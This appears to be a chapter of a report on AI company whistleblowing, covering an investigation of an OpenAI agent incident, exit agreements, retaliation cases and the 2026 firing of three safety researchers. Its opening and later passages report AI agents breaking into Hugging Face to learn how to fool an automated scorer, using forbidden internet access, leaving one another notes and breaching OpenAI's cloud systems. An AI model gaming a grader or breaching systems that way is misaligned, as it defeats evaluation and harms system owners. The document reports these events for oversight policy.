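OpenAI let outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour only after the attack was public, when it invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices, beginning on 29 July. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They received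 about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

With this access, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the test answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report instead describes the models as trying to find or steal the answers. An outside evaluator with good access can therefore understand an incident at least as well as many of the staff, which weakens premise 2.

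But that access had limits. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators covered and could redact anything not yet public, though they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or how OpenAI had investigated itself. They stand by their findings, but admit that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. An employee who was at the company in May could have told them about events they had no permission to study.

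Staff have a clearer advantage over outsiders when a company understands an incident and keeps quiet about it. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) accuse OpenAI of doing this with at least one other incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The three support AI whistleblowers, so they are hardly neutral. They quote Altman as responding that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". If their account is right, staff who knew of the incident could have told outsiders weeks earlier.

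### The chance that somebody reports a problem

How likely a problem is to come out depends partly on how many people know of it. Suppose that n people do, and that each independently reports it with probability q. The chance that one particular person stays silent is 1 − q, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Nobody has measured q, the chance that an AI company employee who knows about a problem will report it, so these numbers are only illustrative. If q is 2% and 50 people know, the chance of at least one report is about 64%. If only five people know, it falls to about 10%. If 50 people know but q is 1%, it is about 39%.

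Compartmentalisation, or telling employees only what their own work requires, lowers n, the number of people who understand a problem. It also helps protect a dangerous model from thieves and spies, so companies have good reason to do it. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies limit access to their most capable internal systems to staff who need it, possibly with security clearances. By this arithmetic, a company that followed their advice and cut the number of people who understood a problem from 50 to five would also remove most of the chance that an insider would report it. Stix and colleagues also recommend that companies share critical safety information with cleared staff and government agencies, which could make up for some of the loss.

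Fear of retaliation makes employees less likely to speak up. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could name the employee who exposed a fraud, that person alleged that they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed as a result. A colleague who sees this happen may well decide to keep quiet.

The formula also holds only if people decide independently, and fear tends to reach everyone at once. Suppose that half the time staff are frightened and nobody reports anything, while the other half q is 4%. The average is still 2%, but with 50 people the chance of at least one report falls from 64% to about 44%. When staff are frightened, even a hundred more witnesses would make no difference. A single public dismissal could therefore do more to hide problems than the same amount of fear spread among people who decide separately.

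One person's report may also encourage others to come forward. This does not raise the chance of a first report, which is all the formula measures, but a story is harder to dismiss when several people confirm it.

### What staff themselves cannot see or prove

The formula includes the number of people who know of a problem, and the Hugging Face case shows that this number may be small. The team in May saw stray messages and forbidden internet access, and the responders in July saw a compromised internal service. Apparently nobody connected these observations before the attack and concluded that the agents might break into another company. An internal system that collected such observations in one place might have helped staff do so.

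Much of what a company could know is also in records that no person has read. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI's own staff face the same volume every day. Better monitoring could bring some of this to people's attention. Constantin reports that OpenAI replayed the July events through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That is the company's own claim about an attack it already understood, and we don't yet know how well the monitors would detect an unfamiliar one.

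People who see the same facts may disagree about how dangerous a situation is. The on-call staff in June knew that agents were using a test in an unintended way and judged that it could continue. They may have been careless, or may have made a reasonable call that turned out badly. Either way, someone who thinks a problem is minor will not report it, even if they are protected from retaliation.

Some employees will raise false alarms. If 1,000 people each had a 0.5% chance of raising one in a given year, at least one false alarm would be almost certain. A regulator or journalist who hears from an insider therefore has good reason to ask for proof, which is hard to supply. Someone who had called a newspaper in June to say that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another notes would have been right, but would probably have struggled to explain why it mattered.

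According to The Decoder, METR thinks that after an incident, independent investigators should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. An employee could rarely answer such questions from memory, but she could tell investigators where to look. To convince them on her own, she would need test results, logs or internal messages, which a confidentiality agreement is likely to forbid her to share.

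## Contracts that limit what staff may say

In 2024 OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from criticising the company at all, which went far beyond keeping test results and logs secret. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Premise 3, that staff can bear the consequences of speaking out, depends heavily on clauses like these, which vary a good deal in what they forbid.

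### What each clause forbids

A safety researcher might know that her managers released a model even though it had failed an internal test of whether it would help someone attack a power grid.

A confidentiality clause, the core of a non-disclosure agreement, bars staff from sharing the company's confidential information. An employee bound by one may not give outsiders confidential test results, logs or managers' messages about them. She may still comment on anything public, including how a model behaves once it is on sale, and give opinions that reveal no secrets. Such a clause normally allows judgements like Leike's public complaint that OpenAI had neglected safety.

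A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, wherever the facts come from. Under a broad one, a former employee could not call the company reckless, even if she relied only on newspaper reports. Truth is a defence to libel but usually not to breaching this kind of clause, because she has promised not to criticise. She could describe her old job neutrally, discuss AI risk in general and argue for a law that requires testing before release. If a journalist asked whether her former employer would pass such tests, she would have to decline to answer. Some of these clauses are mutual, so the company also promises not to criticise her.

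A condition on vested equity penalises an employee for refusing to sign a further promise or for breaking one, but does not itself forbid her from saying anything. If she refuses to sign, she may still say whatever her earlier confidentiality agreement allows, though she may lose shares she has already earned. With ordinary severance pay, the company offers something extra in return for a signature, and an employee who declines keeps what she already had.

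Other clauses restrict reporting to regulators. Some require an employee to notify the company or get its permission first, so her employer learns that she plans to report. Others let her report but make her give up any reward, which can be large. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts it at 10 to 30% of the money the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. An SEC rule described in Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible securities violation. She could therefore report one directly to the SEC, whatever her contract required. However, a failed safety test is not necessarily a securities violation.

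### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned within days of each other, and Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper offered an explanation for why former staff said so little. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), she reported for Vox that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

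On 22 May Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. OpenAI's termination letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose their vested units, but in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. One of these employees asked for another week to consult a lawyer, and OpenAI insisted on the deadline. The other asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI replied that not signing could affect their equity and that it was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". In return for signing, OpenAI offered only the equity that people had already earned.

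Most departing employees gave in. When one refused and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his units and instead said he could not sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo also refused to sign. He had left OpenAI because he no longer believed it would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. Piper wrote that he had confirmed giving up "what would have likely turned out to be a huge sum of money". OpenAI later said it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who did not sign, so he presumably kept his. But when he refused, he had good reason to think he would lose it. Refusing also left him free to criticise OpenAI by name, as he later did in the press.

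OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May Sam Altman apologised in a post. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said the company had never used it and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

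The leaked documents make these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter that contained the 60-day condition. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity. Those papers cancelled the vested equity of departing staff who did not sign a release within 60 days, and let the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce the equity of anyone it dismissed to zero. Altman's signature shows that he could have known about the provision, but doesn't prove that he had read it. According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov stated in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration is one person's account.

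OpenAI changed its terms within a week of Piper's first article. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported on 23 May that the company had removed the wording from its standard exit contract and was releasing "the majority" of former employees from their promises. The company's statement, which Quartz reproduced, excluded people from the release if their non-disparagement provision was mutual.

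For a while, outsiders could not tell how many people were free to talk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported their release by 30 May. Others may have been free but seen no reason to announce it. The title refers to "warrant canaries", notices in which internet companies state that they have never received a secret order for customers' data. A company that receives such an order takes the notice down, which warns customers without breaking the secrecy order. Similarly, former staff could announce that they are free to criticise OpenAI, and readers could then wonder whether those who stay silent are still bound.

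The dispute next reached the SEC. Representatives of one or more anonymous whistleblowers sent the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, a letter dated 1 July that referred to a formal complaint they had filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have led to penalties for staff who took concerns to federal regulators, as The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) first reported. The agreements also appeared to require staff to ask permission before going to a regulator, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to bar such reports.

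Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman about the complaint on 1 August. He asked how many requests OpenAI had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had permitted each one (Grassley, 2024). The answers would have shown whether OpenAI had a permission rule in practice. Grassley's staff had asked the company for its agreements in July, and his spokeswoman told reporters that OpenAI had not yet supplied them (Press Herald, 2024).

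The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. It usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have dropped the matter or may still be looking into it. Debevoise notes that the agency has since given less priority to cases about agreements that impede whistleblowers. But it brought one in May 2026 against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements made former staff waive whistleblower rewards. According to Morrison Foerster, 148 people had signed and the fine was $148,000, much less than many earlier penalties for similar violations. At that rate of $1,000 per agreement, OpenAI would have paid $500,000 for 500 agreements. Investors valued the company at about $80 billion in 2024, so such a fine would hardly have deterred it.

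### Why an unused threat still works

Altman may well be right that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, but the threat could still have done harm. If everyone signs and keeps quiet, the company has no reason to cancel anything. Most departing employees signed the paperwork when they received it, which is better evidence of the threat's effect than the lack of cancellations.

Suppose the researcher has $2 million in vested units and believes there is a 5% chance that the company would cancel them if she refused to sign. Her expected loss from refusing is 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000. Most people would pay more than that to avoid the risk, because the loss would wipe out nearly everything they own. If she has $300,000 in other savings, and each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her (a common assumption in economics), she would pay up to about $223,000 to avoid it. She can avoid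 it for free by signing. The public might gain a great deal from her criticism, but she alone would bear the loss.

The threat does not have to be very credible, because even a 5% chance is frightening when the stake is this large. A seven-day deadline adds to the pressure by leaving little time to find a lawyer who could say whether the threat would stand up in court.

The company has a further hold over staff because shares in a private company are hard to sell. Employees of a listed company can sell vested shares on the stock market. At OpenAI in 2024, staff had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company occasionally let current and former employees sell their equity. The incorporation papers gave OpenAI full discretion over who could take part, so it could let a critic keep her equity, as Altman promised, and still prevent her from selling it.

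The threat of being excluded from sales can also keep people quiet for longer than the threat of losing their units when they leave. A former employee who refused to sign and kept her units would still want to sell them at later tender offers, so she would have a reason not to annoy the company for as long as it stayed private. Vox asked about this, and an OpenAI spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and the company did not expect that to change. When Vox published, OpenAI had not promised to stop excluding people who refused to sign or who criticised it.

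### What had changed by 2026

OpenAI dropped both the general ban on criticism and the threat to cancel vested equity. Its later *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, tells staff that they are always free to report to an outside authority and need not notify the company first (OpenAI, 2026). It names the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline, among others.

The same policy, however, lists leaks to the media as misconduct and treats taking documents out of the company's systems as theft, unless the law protects the employee who does it. The researcher could therefore tell California's attorney general about the failed test without warning OpenAI, but she could not give a journalist the results. This falls short of the open letter's fourth principle, which would protect staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.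 An appendix for the European Union comes closer, as it states that EU law may protect public disclosure, for example when an authority has not acted in time.

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on an online forum that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but acknowledged that it had put them into severance agreements by default and into some employment contracts outside the United States. It had begun removing them on 1 June, two weeks after Piper's article about OpenAI. He also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention that they had signed them. A former employee disputed this, replying that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to reveal that it existed. McCandlish then wrote that everyone was now free to say they had signed one, whatever their agreement said,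 although Anthropic would still honour its mutual agreements.

People who refused to sign a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause at Anthropic lost severance pay but kept the equity they had earned, so refusing cost them less than at OpenAI. But at both companies, a secret ban on criticism misleads outsiders, who may take silence for approval. *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (November 2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, credited Anthropic with publicly giving up these clauses.

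Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a similar change, and there is no public evidence that it threatened vested equity as OpenAI did. Google pays employees partly in listed shares, which they can sell without waiting for a tender offer. This may be one reason the only current employee who signed the 2024 letter by name worked at Google DeepMind, though a single signature is weak evidence.

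Anthropic's staff are now moving into a similar position. The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and opened 34% above their offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Once staff can sell on the open market, Anthropic will no longer decide who can cash in vested shares, and it won't be able to threaten the shares of a former employee who has already sold them.

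Staff may have to wait for that freedom. Under the standard prospectus wording published by the law firm Cooley, holders of one common type of staff share must wait 90 days after the date of the prospectus to sell under the usual exemption. Separate lock-up agreements can make them wait longer. If Anthropic's terms are similar, many of its staff could not yet sell in early December. According to AskFuzz's summary of a report by The Information, Anthropic has also considered requiring all employees to sell on preset schedules. It is not clear whether the company went ahead.

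A stock market listing also gives staff a new reason to keep quiet. If an employee warns that a model is dangerous, the share price could fall within minutes, reducing her own savings and those of all her colleagues. Even after a listing, she would normally forfeit any unvested shares if she left.

### Where secrecy is justified

AI companies have strong reasons for confidentiality. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it and could remove its safeguards. Details of training methods would help competitors catch up, and a description of an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own cloud systems. If an employee had published the details before the company replaced the exposed credentials, the damage could have been much worse. The signatories of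 the 2024 letter accepted that trade secrets need protection.

The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws that contain whistleblower protections, arguing that these protections could expose trade secrets. Whether that risk justifies silence depends on what the employee wants to disclose.

| What a former researcher might say | Would it help a thief, attacker or competitor? | Typical confidentiality clause | Broad non-disparagement clause |
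|---|---|---|---|
| How to reach the servers that hold the weights | Yes, greatly | Forbids | Forbids if it makes the company look careless |
| How the company trained its latest model | Yes | Forbids | Usually allows |
| The model failed a test, with the exact prompts used | Possibly | Forbids | Forbids |
| Managers cut a month of testing to a week | Hardly | Usually forbids | Forbids |
| The company's published safety plan is weak | No | Allows | Forbids |
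| "I no longer trust the leadership" | No | Allows | Forbids |

The last two rows show why trade secrets cannot justify a ban on criticism. The confidentiality clause already forbids statements that reveal a secret, so a non-disparagement clause only adds restrictions on statements that reveal nothing confidential. For the same reason, security also does not justify the ban.

Companies can also defend these clauses on the grounds that someone who leaves on bad terms may have a partial or unfair view of events, and that the company may be unable to reply without revealing private facts about her or her colleagues. Many ordinary employers use such clauses in severance agreements for this reason. But those employers are trying to protect their reputations, and libel law already offers a remedy for damaging falsehoods. When a company says its technology could endanger the public, the public has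 a strong interest in hearing what former staff think of it, even if some of them are unfair.

The two rows about testing are harder to judge. A company can reasonably keep the exact prompts out of the newspapers, because they might teach someone how to misuse the model. It has much less reason to hide that managers cut the testing short, since a competitor would learn almost nothing from that about how to build a model. A confidentiality clause that covers everything an employee learns at work restricts both kinds of information in the same way.

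Even for the prompts, the case for secrecy is weaker when a regulator receives them. An official can read them without passing them to a competitor, and can judge from them whether the company ignored a danger. Officials can leak too, and attackers can break into government systems, so the company could reasonably ask for a secure way to hand over the most sensitive files. The company can arrange that without knowing which employee is reporting, and making her give up a reward does not protect any secrets.

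## Retaliation against technology workers who speak out

OpenAI has dropped its threat to cancel the vested equity of former staff who criticise it. But it can still dismiss current staff, who would then normally lose their unvested shares. A company that dismisses an employee soon after she raises a concern almost always gives some other reason. Outsiders must then judge whether that reason is the real one, usually without seeing the evidence.

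### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Retaliation is harm that an employer does to someone for raising a concern. Dismissal is the most visible kind, but a demotion, a bad reference or a quiet warning to other employers also counts. The harm is usually easy to document, but showing that the employer acted because of the concern is much harder, since this depends on what managers were thinking. One approach is to ask what would have happened if the employee had kept quiet but done everything else the same.

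Suppose a safety researcher tells the board that managers cut a test short. A month later the company dismisses her for copying work files to her own laptop, which she did. If the company dismisses everyone who copies files, it has not retaliated, even if her managers were glad to see her go. But if it usually ignores the practice and enforced the rule only because of what she told the board, the stated reason is a pretext, even though it is true. Proof that she copied the files therefore doesn't establish why the company dismissed her.

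Employers can also have mixed motives. Her managers might have given her only a warning for copying the files and tolerated her complaint to the board, but dismissed her because of the two together. This is retaliation, because she would have kept her job if she had stayed quiet. The company could truthfully reply that she would also have kept it if she had followed the rule. Statutes differ on how large a part the complaint must have played in the dismissal before the employer is liable.

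The best evidence of retaliation is usually how the company treated other people who broke the same rule, but the company controls the files that would show this. A worker's case is also stronger if managers discussed the complaint in writing, skipped their usual disciplinary steps or changed their explanation later.

The timing of a dismissal, which people often cite as evidence of retaliation, is weaker evidence for safety researchers than for most employees. If an accountant raises one serious concern in ten years and loses his job within a month of it, the timing is suspicious, because an unrelated dismissal would have only about a 1 in 120 chance of falling in that month. But a safety researcher may raise concerns every month as part of her job, so any dismissal will come soon after one of them.

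### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happened to 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Beri and Baker picked the cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. Many of their results are ranges because the sources left some answers unclear. The lower figure counts every unclear case as a no, and the upper figure counts every unclear case as a yes.

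Of the 30 whistleblowers studied, 57–67% suffered retaliation. The most common forms were harassment (27–37%) and unjust termination (20–30%), and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57%, made little or no difference to 23–40% and helped 17–30%. Only four (13%) sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but two later lost it.

The sample has two serious biases, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people whose disclosures succeeded and whose cases became well known. They think the figure for anonymity is probably too low because a named whistleblower makes a better news story.

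The effect of the same biases on the figure for retaliation is harder to guess. A dismissal also makes a better story, so famous cases may exaggerate how often employers retaliate. But the lists leave out people whose employers frightened them into dropping a complaint. The sample is also small. Even if it were perfectly representative, 17 to 20 cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 80%.

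Surveys of ordinary employees produce quite different rates of retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, regularly surveys employees about misconduct at work. In its 2021 report, 79% of the American employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017.

One reason for the difference is that survey respondents decide for themselves what counts as retaliation and why it happened. They may count no longer being invited to meetings, and the survey doesn't include their managers' accounts. Beri and Baker counted only what they could support from published sources. The survey also covers complaints of every kind, most of which never leave the company. The survey's retaliation rate nearly doubled in three years. It seems unlikely that American managers' behavior changed that much, so some of the rise may reflect how people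 interpreted the question or the unusual conditions of 2020.

In the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the named employees alleged retaliation, but they had accused large companies of fraud, and managers there had a lot to lose. None of the three figures measures the chance that an AI company will dismiss a researcher for raising a safety concern.

### Protests at Google and Microsoft

Many of the best-known retaliation disputes in the technology industry arose from protests about a company's customers or working conditions. These cases bear on AI safety because they show how employers react to organised dissent. But the protesters were putting pressure on the company over contracts or conduct the public usually knew about already, rather than claiming to reveal a hidden danger.

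On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The following April, two of the organisers told colleagues that managers had retaliated against them. Meredith Whittaker, who worked on AI ethics, said Google had told her to give up that work and her role at the AI Now Institute, a research centre she had co-founded. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, said her manager had demoted her and told her to take medical leave although she was not ill. Google reversed the demotion after she hired a lawyer. The company denied retaliation and said it routinely reassigned and reorganised staff. Both women left within a few months, and no court appears to have ruled on their claims.

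In April 2024, Google staff occupied offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people within days, and the organisers put the eventual total at about 50. Google said everyone it fired had taken part in disruption, such as preventing colleagues from working. The organisers replied that some had been bystanders. Fired workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects collective action by employees.

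Microsoft dismissed staff over similar protests in 2025. In April, Ibtihal Aboussad, an engineer, interrupted a speech at the company's fiftieth-anniversary event to accuse it of supplying AI to the Israeli military. Microsoft dismissed her and told her she could have raised her concerns confidentially with her manager. It also cut short the notice period of a second engineer, Vaniya Agrawal, who had interrupted another part of the event. In August, it dismissed four more workers after demonstrations that included a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. The company cited serious breaches of policy and risks to safety.

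In the 2024 and 2025 cases, neither company denied dismissing people because of the protests. The companies and the protesters disagreed about whether the protesters' conduct justified dismissal. An employer can object to people occupying an office without objecting to their opinions. One test is whether Google would have tolerated a sit-in about an uncontroversial subject, such as parking. An employee who warns quietly about a risk causes no disruption, so an employer that wants to dismiss her has to give some other reason.

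### Dismissals after warnings about AI

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including bias and environmental harm. Google told its employees who had worked on the paper to withdraw it or remove their names. Gebru asked for an explanation and said that without one she would discuss a date for leaving. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and objected to an email she had sent colleagues criticising the company. Gebru has always said that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication.

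Mitchell then searched her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its security policies by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of its systems. If both accounts are accurate, she broke a rule to document what she believed was discrimination. No public ruling has settled whether Google retaliated against either of them.

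OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and accused him of leaking information. The details became public only in June, when he gave his account in an interview. The blogger thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that these were the details "at least according to Leopold". Aschenbrenner said he had received a formal warning for sending board members a memo that said OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that the memo was a major reason it dismissed him rather than warning him again. If that is true, he would have kept his job had he stayed quiet about security, and the dismissal was retaliation even if he broke a rule. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told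 the New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by the campaign group Demand Progress in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, an accusation she flatly denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger legal protection, argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. If OpenAI's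 account is accurate, the company cannot easily clear itself in public either without exposing the employee who complained.

Google accused Mitchell of mishandling information, and OpenAI made the same accusation against Aschenbrenner and, in 2026, three more researchers. Such accusations may be justified, because the information is valuable and companies need to punish people who steal it. But someone worried about a danger tends to gather evidence and consult knowledgeable outsiders, and both can easily break a confidentiality rule. If the rule is so broad that most staff occasionally break it, managers can also find a violation by almost anyone they want to dismiss. Until the company says what the person did and how it treats others who do the same, the accusation is poor evidence of either misconduct or retaliation.

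### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. It later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI and the researchers both said the dismissals happened that week.

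All three had worked on ways to monitor AI models. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and people can read these steps for signs that it is about to misbehave. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang and others, that urged companies to preserve this ability. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reconstruction by three Wall Street Journal reporters, describes how the three researchers argued for this at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. At the time, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps.

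By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal for companies to agree not to build such models. It resembled one by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt helped to analyse the records for that investigation. Korbak says he objected internally that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for safety research, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Wang and more than a thousand other staff of AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for slower development of the most advanced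 AI.

#### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company told staff it was investigating a leak.

Security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny ever sharing any with anyone outside the company.

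Each of the three fired OpenAI researchers reports hearing a different reason for the firing. The table draws on Hindustan Times and on the researchers' public posts, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
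|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through channels that OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She once needed the access for work and asked OpenAI nearly a year ago to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

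Korbak says he received no details about what he had done wrong and nothing in writing. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms at the time, and that staff no longer knew where they stood, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end those partnerships.

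OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The statement referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company said it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the researchers that the whole industry needed to keep models monitorable. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

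OpenAI has added little detail since. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself. This makes it harder to understand what Wang did wrong, since she says the access was the only reason she heard.

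#### Which account the evidence favours

Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", and several facts support him. OpenAI dismissed three prominent critics at the same time, weeks after they had argued with colleagues about outside access and the design of future models. They say it put nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to send its specific concerns directly to the three of them, so employee privacy would not explain withholding those concerns from them. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI's statement did not make clear whether it had told them what the further breach was.

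The main evidence against retaliation is how much criticism OpenAI had already tolerated. Thezvi collected some of the researchers' earlier posts. Balesni had written while working there that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. If criticism alone led to dismissal, the company would presumably have dismissed them sooner, along with other staff who signed the July letter. OpenAI also had a real reason to investigate, because somebody had apparently given The Information details about Astra that the company wanted to keep secret. Other companies keep model designs secret too. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access close to that of its own employees, it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

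The disappearing messages prove very little, since a person might use them to leak secrets or to guard against hackers. But they also removed evidence that might have cleared the researchers. A company that lets staff discuss an incident with outside investigators has good reason to want those conversations on systems it can check later, though it needs to tell staff so beforehand. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules for such contacts.

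A mixed motive fits the known facts about as well as either side's account. Managers may have come to distrust people who were close to outside safety organisations, and then judged their handling of information more harshly than they would have judged someone else's. In that case, the managers could sincerely believe that they had dismissed nobody for raising concerns. The researchers would also be right that they lost their jobs because of their safety work, since that work required the contacts that led managers to distrust them.

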